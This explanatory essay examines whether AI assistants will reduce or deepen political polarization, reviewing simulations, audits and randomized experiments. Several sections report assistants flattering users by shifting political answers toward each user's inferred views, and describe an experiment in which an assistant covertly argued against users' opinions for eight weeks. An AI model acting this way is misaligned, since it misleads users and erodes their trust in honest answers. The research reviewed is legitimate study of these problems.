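- Companies compete to sell expert-level intelligence, and false or partisan answers damage the product and expose them to lawsuits. Vox adds that a law firm won't pay for inaccurate summaries of cases, however entertaining they are.
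- Assistants may be better at persuading people than experts are. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams points out that they can answer anyone's particular questions without getting tired, and that conceding a point to one doesn't cost a person any status.

According to a second Hvylya article, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests largely on his own use of assistants. He also expects the effect to be marginal. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the information environment.

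The argument from incentives is stronger for facts than for values. A law firm needs a model that gets the case law right, but it has no commercial reason to care how the model answers a teenager who asks whether abortion should be legal. Competition over accuracy could therefore bring people's beliefs about vaccines closer together without reducing their disagreements about abortion.

### What Burn-Murdoch measured

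The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the forecast in a Financial Times article on March 28, 2026, headlined "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026).

According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had several assistants discuss each one repeatedly with users simulated by language models. Half of the simulated users had no political background, and half had a persona based on a real American's beliefs. He matched simulated users with assistants using YouGov data on which assistants partisans prefer.

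Grok's answers moved conversations towards the centre-right, while answers from GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. Most simulated users therefore shifted slightly left or right, but those at either extreme shifted towards the centre. The same pattern held on average even when the assistants knew the user's politics. Burn-Murdoch also found that the assistants almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about vaccines or rigged elections, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

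The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × assistant's position

If so, much of the convergence comes from the formula. Suppose one user is at 0 on a ten-point scale, another is at 10, and an assistant always answers at 4. If each user moves a fifth of the way toward that answer, they end up at 0.8 and 8.8, and the gap between them falls from 10 to 8. The gap would fall to 8 whatever answer the assistant gave them both, even an extreme one.

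The gap shrinks less if the assistant adapts to its users. Let *k* be the difference between the answers two users get, as a share of the difference between their own views. Then:

new gap = (0.8 + 0.2 × *k*) × old gap

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer has a *k* of 0, and one that exactly mirrors each user has a *k* of 1, which leaves the gap unchanged. The gap can grow only if the answers are further apart than the users are. So Burn-Murdoch's test can establish where assistants' answers lie and that they are less spread out than people's opinions. It can't detect pessimists' main worry, that people who hear their own view repeated back to them become surer of it or more extreme.

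Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science*, which LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarizes. That study measured how far assistants could move real people when researchers had set them to persuade, which is very different from an ordinary chat. Rosen-Birch's charge that Burn-Murdoch completely ignored flattery seems too strong, because half the simulated users had political personas. But Burn-Murdoch's analysis didn't measure opinion change in real people, so it is evidence about what assistants tell people, and the effect on users is an assumption.

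The scale may also mislead. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, reports after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch that he chose data that accentuate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the movement away from the extremes was away from ordinary Democratic views.

### Two objections to the idea itself

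From Arse to Elbow also accuses the optimists of crude technological determinism, the belief that a technology's nature dictates its social effects. It argues that existing powers take control of each new medium. The English state gave the Stationers' Company a monopoly on printing, so the press did not open publishing to the masses. Radio was open to amateurs before large companies and state broadcasters took over most of the spectrum.

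Television in the United States was a converging medium when three networks shared the audience, and a diverging one after cable made room for Fox News. West Germany's private channels, operating under different rules, produced no equivalent of Fox. If the same technology can either moderate or polarize opinion, we can't forecast AI assistants' effect from how they work today. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that AI's consequences will come from its collision with complex institutions and are impossible to predict, though researchers can study them as they happen.

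Despite this, Williams's argument partly holds, because it relies on how companies make money as well as on the technology. But that means the forecast holds only as long as they keep making money the same way.

The second objection is that even if views do converge, this may not be desirable, because expert opinion is sometimes wrong and somebody has to notice. Suppose five independent newspapers each have a 50% chance of spotting a particular mistake. The chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If everyone relies on one assistant with the same 50% chance of spotting it, the chance that it is missed rises to 50%. Farrell and Shalizi add that developers who train a model to perform well on average accept worse performance in rare situations, which is where a neglected but correct view is likely to be.

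Matthews and Williams both concede the risk. A country can be less polarized because people with airtime aren't allowed to object. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

### The case for hardening

The opposite forecast is based on sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on human ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Audits now show clearly that sycophancy affects political answers.

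Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. With a "progressive Democrat" label, the share was between 85% and 93%. So the left-leaning consensus that assistants might spread largely disappears for users who say they are conservative.

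Most people don't announce their party before asking a question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) therefore ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In each conversation, the user revealed a view through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The table shows the results on abortion for four of the assistants, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that set out both sides without endorsing either count as refusals, and the averages exclude all refusals.

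| Assistant | Refused to take a position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Google's Gemma refused every time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda points out that an average score hides these differences, because an assistant that refuses everybody and one that tells each side what it wants to hear can both average 5.

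These results fit Burn-Murdoch's forecast better than either camp might expect. If the strongest partisans stand at 0 and 10, GPT-5.5's answers were about a third as far apart as the users' own positions, for a *k* of 0.36. By his formula, the gap between users would then shrink by 13%, compared with 20% for an assistant that didn't adapt. For DeepSeek, on the minority of occasions when it took a position, *k* was about 0.8 and the gap would shrink by only 4%. Assistants usually lean towards the user's view but hold it less strongly, so a strong opponent of abortion hears a milder version of their own view. We can't tell from an audit whether that moderates them or reassures them.

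Assistants adapt less on settled questions. Timoneda found that five of the six held firm on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed, and that Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. But *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view 60% to 90% of the time in simulated conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources to each side. The simulated users were language models too, so they may not have behaved like real people.

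Personalization could increase the effect as assistants remember more about each user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models and found that answers shifted in response to either a description of the user's political type or an opinion the user stated. Models sensitive to one were not necessarily sensitive to the other, so a company could train a model not to flatter users' opinions and still have one that stereotypes users by their profiles. The combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two, which limits how far the answers drift as a user reveals more.

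Under Burn-Murdoch's formula, the gap could widen only if each camp used its own assistant, since the assistants' answers could be further apart than their users' views. Such products exist. In late 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots. Arya, from the social network Gab, landed at the far right of the scale and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning, probably because it runs on Perplexity. A partisan assistant can evidently be built, but these two don't look like serious competition for ChatGPT.

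### Pressures that could change the answers

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization, predict that advertising will make AI assistants flatter users more. They note that OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. The ads were live by February, and within six weeks they were earning an annualized $100 million or more. OpenAI says that ads don't influence answers. Brady and Finkel don't find this reassuring, because they think a company that earns money from attention will gradually design its product to hold attention, and people rarely come back to be challenged.

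But assistants also earn money from businesses that need accurate work. According to Vox, a company could in principle offer a rigorous model to lawyers and a flattering one to everyone else, but this would be difficult in practice because bias in one area tends to damage performance in others. I find Timoneda's results more worrying. All six assistants, including those that refused to take sides on abortion, adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so developers already have models that flatter on some topics and not on others.

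Owners can also change a model's politics directly. In July 2025, Grok's answer to what most threatens Western civilization was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version answered low fertility. But later that year, Brookings found that Grok had moved right on one political quiz and still scored as an "establishment liberal" on another. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

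On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), the main requirement is that developers not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs, though national security systems may be exempt. The order covers only purchasing, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the government is a very large customer, and its terms could affect the whole industry as companies compete for contracts, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025).

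Under the order, an answer that follows the consensus among social scientists could count as biased. Its opening section, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology, and Brookings notes that its list of biases includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many social scientists use. A cautious company might respond by having its model refuse more political questions, which would give the model less power to moderate or harden users' opinions. Brookings saw no rightward shift in the mainstream chatbots except Grok, but found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor.

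### Where the evidence stops

Both forecasts have good evidence for the first step in a media explanation of opinion change, which is that the new medium offers people something different. The forecast of moderation can draw on evidence that assistants agree with each other on facts, and the opposite forecast on evidence that their answers change with the user.

The evidence for exposure is incomplete. Timoneda cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, and Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use was to ask for information. Neither figure measures how often people ask about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) falls between the two camps and predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

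Both sides draw on studies of other situations to predict how assistants will change attitudes. Optimists cite experiments in which assistants talked people out of conspiracy theories, but Brady and Finkel object that researchers had designed those assistants to challenge users. Pessimists mostly infer harm from assistants' tendency to flatter users. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) link ChatGPT's release to sharper ideological division on Reddit, but Reddit is only one forum. Almost none of the evidence on either side concerns hostility between parties, which can persist even when people agree about a video or a vaccine.

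Both forecasts base the size of the effect on a comparison with social media. Burn-Murdoch presents assistants as its opposite, and Brady and Finkel call them "a more potent version" of it. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that social media did a lot to polarize the public, but quitting Facebook barely reduced hostility, and switching X's algorithm on or off didn't measurably change it. Williams himself disputes the usual account of social media's effect. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argues that social media mattered mainly because it removed gatekeepers and so revealed and normalized views that many people already held. If he is right, assistants that reflect expert opinion won't make those views disappear, because the people who hold them can still find each other on X.

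## What experiments with AI assistants have measured

Both forecasts depend on how assistants affect the people who use them, which many researchers have now tested in randomized experiments. In a typical experiment, a paid participant spends a few minutes discussing a topic with a chatbot that the researchers have instructed how to behave. The results depend heavily on whether the chatbot is told to persuade participants, answer their questions or agree with them.

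### Arguing people towards the other side

Assistants can change political opinions quickly when researchers instruct them to persuade. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports some shifts of around 10 points. A study in *Science* the same year, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that long conversations containing a lot of information were the most persuasive.

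Persuasion by a chatbot, like persuasion by Fox News, narrows the gap between opponents only if it moves people towards the other side. Researchers who want to reduce polarization therefore instruct the chatbot to argue against each participant's view.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could moderate the views of 811 Americans on US support for Ukraine. They rated how strongly the United States should support Ukraine on a scale from 1 to 7, and Walter excluded anyone who chose the middle option, keeping support at its current level. One group then talked to a chatbot that had six minutes to argue for that option, while a comparison group's chatbot affirmed their existing view. The first group ended up 0.39 points closer to the middle than the comparison group, and a significant effect remained a month later. The gap between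 liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 points to 1.58 in the first group and went from 1.80 to 1.84 in the comparison group.

Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, suggests that conversation may add little to the effect of the arguments. Participants discussed immigration with a chatbot or with a person who earned a bonus for persuading them, or they read the same arguments as plain text. Their average distance from the middle fell by 0.14 points with the chatbot, 0.10 with the person and 0.24 with the text, but these differences were not statistically significant.

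Even these changes may be partly chance, because every participant received some form of persuasion, leaving no unpersuaded group for comparison. Someone with a fairly neutral view might answer 5 one moment and 4 the next. Since Walter excluded everyone who started at 4, some drift towards the middle would probably have happened without persuasion. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) did compare chatbots with a solitary task, writing an essay. Among 527 Americans, debating a chatbot was no better overall at improving feelings towards opponents, although only 58 people wrote essays.

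### Feelings towards opponents improve, then fade

An assistant can moderate people's opinions without making them feel any warmer toward their opponents. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in which chatbots argued against whichever of four political views each participant held most strongly. One chatbot acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions, and another was blunt. A comparison group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

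Both chatbots' arguments made views less extreme, the attentive one's by 0.27 standard deviations and the blunt one's by 0.28. But people felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer towards those who disagreed with them after the attentive chatbot than after the firefighter chat, and 0.55 warmer than after the blunt chatbot. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have brought people's opinions closer together while making them colder towards those who disagreed with them. Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the chat, so these effects may not have lasted.

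Two other studies measured feelings between Democrats and Republicans and measured them again later. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 partisans chose an issue and wrote down their position. They then talked to a chatbot that claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, a chatbot from the other party that agreed reduced the thermometer gap by 5.3 points. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making people cooler towards their own side. Neither chatbot changed people's positions on the issue.

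In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) instead had chatbots play a typical member of the other party. The researchers think the conversations reduce animosity by correcting exaggerated beliefs about the other side. Democrats, for example, greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. The Republican chatbot also understated this, but by less, so talking to it still made Democrats' estimates more accurate.

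The table compares effects on warmth towards the other side.

| Experiment | Whom participants rated | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, opponent who agrees | The other party | Own-party chatbot that agrees | +4.3 points | Not detectable after a month |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, 679 Democrats | Republicans | Chat about cats and dogs | +12.2 points | See below |
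| Lira Luttges and colleagues, 1,104 Democrats | Republicans | Chat about cats and dogs | +0.46 standard deviations | +0.05 after a week, not significant |
| Hruschka and Appel, attentive chatbot | People who disagree on one issue | Chat about firefighters | +0.23 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Walter, first experiment | People who disagree about Ukraine | Chatbot that affirmed their view | No significant effect | Not reported |

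Lira Luttges and colleagues combined their two experiments and found that participants were still 0.12 standard deviations warmer after a week. Most of the effect had gone, but it may not have vanished completely.

If everyone's thermometer gap fell permanently by 5.3 points, that would reverse more than a quarter of the corrected national rise of about 19 points, but the measured reduction disappeared within a month. Neither study tested whether having such a conversation every week would sustain the effect.

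Changes in people's opinions on issues may last longer than changes in their feelings. Walter's chatbot had a lasting effect on views about Ukraine but no significant effect on warmth towards people who disagreed. This is evidence against the idea that agreement about facts or policies automatically reduces hostility.

### Looking up facts

Most people don't ask an assistant to argue with them. They want information, and for that the obvious alternative is a search engine.

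*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 1,147 people researched political topics with either an assistant or a search engine. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount. Research with the assistant was slightly quicker. Both groups also moved towards progressive views on the topics they researched, by similar amounts. So if assistants pull people slightly to the left, as John Burn-Murdoch's simulations suggest, ordinary searching may do the same.

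Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but on most measures they did no better than people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher did find an advantage for an assistant. They gave California voters either a chatbot containing the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident.

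These results suggest that people's political knowledge won't change much if they switch from search engines to assistants. They are weak evidence about switching from social media, the change the optimists have in mind, because none of the comparison groups used social media.

It is also uncertain how many people get political information from chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. But when asked where they got political information, only 9% of respondents named chatbots, while 54% named television and 36% social media. Chatbot use has probably grown a lot since then.

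### Assistants that agree with the user

Pessimists worry that flattery will make people's views more extreme, and a chatbot can have this effect if researchers make it flattering enough. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people and found that sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and people more overconfident. According to PsyPost, the researchers warn of AI "echo chambers", partly because people prefer such chatbots and don't notice the flattery.

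But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ordinary assistants had no effect on attitudes in those experiments. Only chatbots instructed to flatter or challenge users had an effect, and only sometimes. This is good evidence that a company could build an assistant that hardens opinion, but not that existing assistants do.

Even deliberate attempts to reinforce people's views often fail. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 after it was instructed to strengthen their views, weaken them or discuss something nonpolitical. Only the instruction to weaken views worked. In another trial by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, a chatbot that supported users' existing beliefs affected those beliefs no differently from the standard version. In Walter's Ukraine experiment,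 the comparison chatbot was also instructed to make people more confident in their views, but the gap between liberals and conservatives hardly widened.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most informative about ordinary flattery, because it included a group that made decisions without an assistant. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an assistant before making it.

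The assistant was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. But it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chat. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed it to flatter more, it narrowed the gap less but still didn't widen it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the ordinary assistant to widen the gap.

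Their explanation is that people learn to discount flattery. Suppose users expect an assistant to overrate their ideas by 2 points out of 10. They then treat a rating of 7 as a 5, which may be lower than their own rating. An assistant that overrates ideas by 4 points would give the same idea a 9, which they would treat as a 7. If this is right, flattery misleads people only when there is more of it than they expect. In line with this, people who rarely used AI moved less towards the other side than regular users did.

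Burn-Murdoch assumed that talking to the same assistant would bring people's views closer together, and this experiment observed that. But most of the decisions had nothing to do with party politics, and the experiment didn't measure hostility. People can also discount what an assistant says more easily when a few dollars are at stake than when it is telling them that their political enemies are as bad as they thought.

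Flattery seems to do more harm in personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made users less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Partisan hostility may be more like these disputes than like investment decisions. A woman who asks an assistant whether her brother was wrong to defend Trump at dinner wants a judgement about a person, and the answer could affect how she feels about Republicans, though none of these experiments tested whether it would.

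### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

No experiment appears to have given a random group of people an ordinary assistant for months, kept a comparison group off assistants, and measured how both groups felt about the other political party. The closest is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which every participant had an assistant and only its behavior was randomized.

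Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, voice input and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in three states to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, some had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

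Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. For a specific proposal of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to support changing by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The assistant argued against each person's existing view, so it moved supporters and opponents of basic income closer together. The gap between them narrowed by the sum of the two groups' shifts, measured in standard deviations.

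| | Opponents moved towards basic income | Supporters moved away from it | Gap narrowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| One open conversation | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Velez and colleagues had not planned to compare supporters with opponents, and their estimates for each group are imprecise. But an experiment that measured only the open conversation would have been misleading about how a persuasive assistant affects people who use it for their own purposes.

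One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40% still never encountered one. Being assigned to the persuasive assistant raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by that share gives the effect on people who received an argument because of their assignment:

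0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity is not the whole explanation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The effect may also have faded between conversations. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a chance to discuss the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. The groups differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

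Users of the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company whose assistant argued harder would probably influence users more per conversation but lose more of them.

The study has important limits as evidence about polarization. It tested only one issue, which doesn't divide the parties neatly, and it didn't measure hostility. It also couldn't detect any effect that the persuasive and unmodified assistants shared, such as the effect of giving everyone similar facts. If assistants moderate opinion in the way Dan Williams expects, both groups would have moderated, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the change.

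### From assigned conversations to chosen ones

In most research on persuasion by AI, participants discuss politics because researchers ask them to. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this "enforced exposure". In everyday use, people decide whether to raise politics, what to ask and when to stop.

Most conversations with assistants aren't about politics. Velez and colleagues found that 0.3% of the conversations on their platform concerned immigration and 0.04% concerned abortion. At ten conversations a week, the minimum participants needed to be paid, the average user would discuss immigration about one and a half times a year and abortion once every five years. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social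 issues, but 0.51% were about elections or voting.

Even in political conversations, 89.5% of what users write is about the practical tasks of finding information, drafting text or working with documents, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper's definition of a political conversation includes asking for help with a benefits form, which is unlikely to change how the user feels about a political party.

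These averages may hide a small group who discuss politics with assistants every day, just as a minority of Americans watch hours of partisan television. Such people are usually the hardest to persuade. They might also choose the conversations that moderate them least, since Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with conversations that challenged their expectations.

People seem more willing to talk to an artificial opponent than a human one. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked partisans to choose between discussing immigration for three minutes with a member of the other party and spending some time contemplating their own death. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of contemplating death if the opponent was human, and 5.06 minutes if it was a chatbot. Although they found the chatbot less unpleasant, this is little reason to expect that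 many people would seek out the conversation.

Short experiments could also underestimate the effects of assistants. People may come to trust an assistant over several years, and small effects could add up. Velez and colleagues found no sign that effects grew over eight weeks, but their participants heard so few arguments that the test was weak. Some lasting effects may also occur when people first adopt an assistant, as seems to have happened with X's algorithm.

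Choice also complicates experiments that do assign conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. Their conversations will be very different because they write different things. Random assignment shows the average effect of being given the rude chatbot but not, by itself, which parts of the conversation mattered. We therefore can't assume that the most effective conversations in an experiment would affect everyone in the same way.

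### Effects on everyone else

Assistants could also change politics by changing what people write to each other. Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with the same months a year earlier, and scored comments from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) based on phrases that members of Congress use. They conclude that ChatGPT made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative, and made everyone less hostile.

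The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than it looks. The table, calculated from their regression results, shows how the average score changed after November 30 in each year.

| | 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed | 2022–23, when it was released | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning users | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning users | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

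Neither group moved noticeably after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre.

That earlier movement may be a statistical artefact. Wang and colleagues classified users as liberal or conservative by their comments between June 1 and December 1, 2021. Someone who happened to use many liberal phrases that autumn would count as liberal, then appear to become more moderate that winter as their language returned to normal. This would affect only the first year, because the second year's comments all came after the classification period.

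It would also be strongest among people who comment rarely, since a few comments are a poor guide to a person's politics. The estimated effect was about four times as large among infrequent commenters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to infrequent commenters using ChatGPT more, and these people's comments did become longer and more like machine-written text. Tests that assumed earlier release dates found no similar polarization, but they don't settle this problem.

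The decline in hostility doesn't match the apparent pattern of ChatGPT use. If ChatGPT made the forum more polite by writing people's comments, hostility should have fallen most among infrequent commenters, who showed more sign of using it. Instead, it fell about three times as much among frequent commenters. More polite comments also don't necessarily mean that people feel warmer towards their opponents.

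Experiments provide better evidence that assistants can affect relations between people, at least briefly. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested rewordings to people arguing about politics online, who could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people more committed to treating opponents as legitimate participants in democracy.

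Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot playing a political opponent makes people more willing to talk to a real one. The experiment included 1,069 partisans. Among those who had talked to the chatbot opponent, 67% chose a conversation with a real member of the other party over contemplating death, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. If the extra conversations went well, the effect could spread to people who never used the chatbot, but the experiment did not test this.

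## How earlier forecasts of social change turned out

The longest of these experiments gave people a persuasive assistant for eight weeks, so any claim about how assistants will affect a country over ten years is still a forecast. How accurate earlier forecasts were gives some idea of how far to trust such claims.

### Social scientists against a straight line

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which social scientists predicted American trends during the pandemic. Teams could choose among 12 measures, including life satisfaction, racial bias, support for each party and political polarization. In the first tournament, 86 teams received monthly figures from January 2017 to March 2020 and predicted the figures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams received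 figures up to September 2020 and predicted those for November 2020 to April 2021.

The tournaments measured polarization as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. If 90% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats approve, the gap is 82 points. This gap also depends on who is president, so it is only a rough substitute for the thermometer gap.

The organizers scored each forecast by comparing its errors with the measure's usual movement:

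score = average error of the forecast ÷ average change from one month to the next in the past data

If the approval gap usually moved by 2 points a month (an invented figure) and a team missed by 4 points on average, its score would be 2, and lower scores are better. Most of the forecasts did poorly by this standard, but the standard is harsh because predicting a pandemic year is harder than predicting next month in calmer times.

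A fairer test compares the social scientists' forecasts with others made for the same task. The organizers gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public. They also generated forecasts with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk from the latest figures, and a straight line through past data.

The social scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They did no better than the public on eight measures. In the first tournament, their polarization forecasts were more accurate than the average of the three methods and apparently more accurate than the public's, though a second analysis found the comparison with the public inconclusive. In the second tournament, the straight-line method's error on polarization was about half theirs.

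Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than those based only on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams that had published research on the topic or taken part in earlier forecasting tournaments also did better. But strategies and team characteristics explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and just one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

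The Forecasting Collaborative suggests that effects found in laboratories may be smaller outside them, and that findings about individuals may not apply to whole societies. Both are reasons to be cautious about predicting AI's effects on society from conversations with chatbots.

The tournaments tested forecasts of trends, though, not effects. Suppose AI assistants lower the thermometer gap by 1 point while a bitter election raises it by 4. Someone who predicted that the gap would fall because of assistants would be wrong about the trend but right about the effect. Checking a forecast of an effect requires an estimate of what the gap would have been without assistants, as well as a later survey.

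### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that how experts reasoned mattered more to their accuracy than their credentials did. He called experts who explain events through one big idea hedgehogs and those who combine many smaller ideas foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

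The foxes were more accurate than the hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range predictions in their own fields, where they knew enough to explain away inconvenient facts. But even the foxes were no more accurate than sophisticated statistical extrapolation.

A forecast that one technology will polarize or reunite a country is typical hedgehog reasoning, so a coherent story from a confident expert is weak evidence for it. The forecast could still be true, and someone with one big idea may occasionally foresee a break in a trend that extrapolation would miss.

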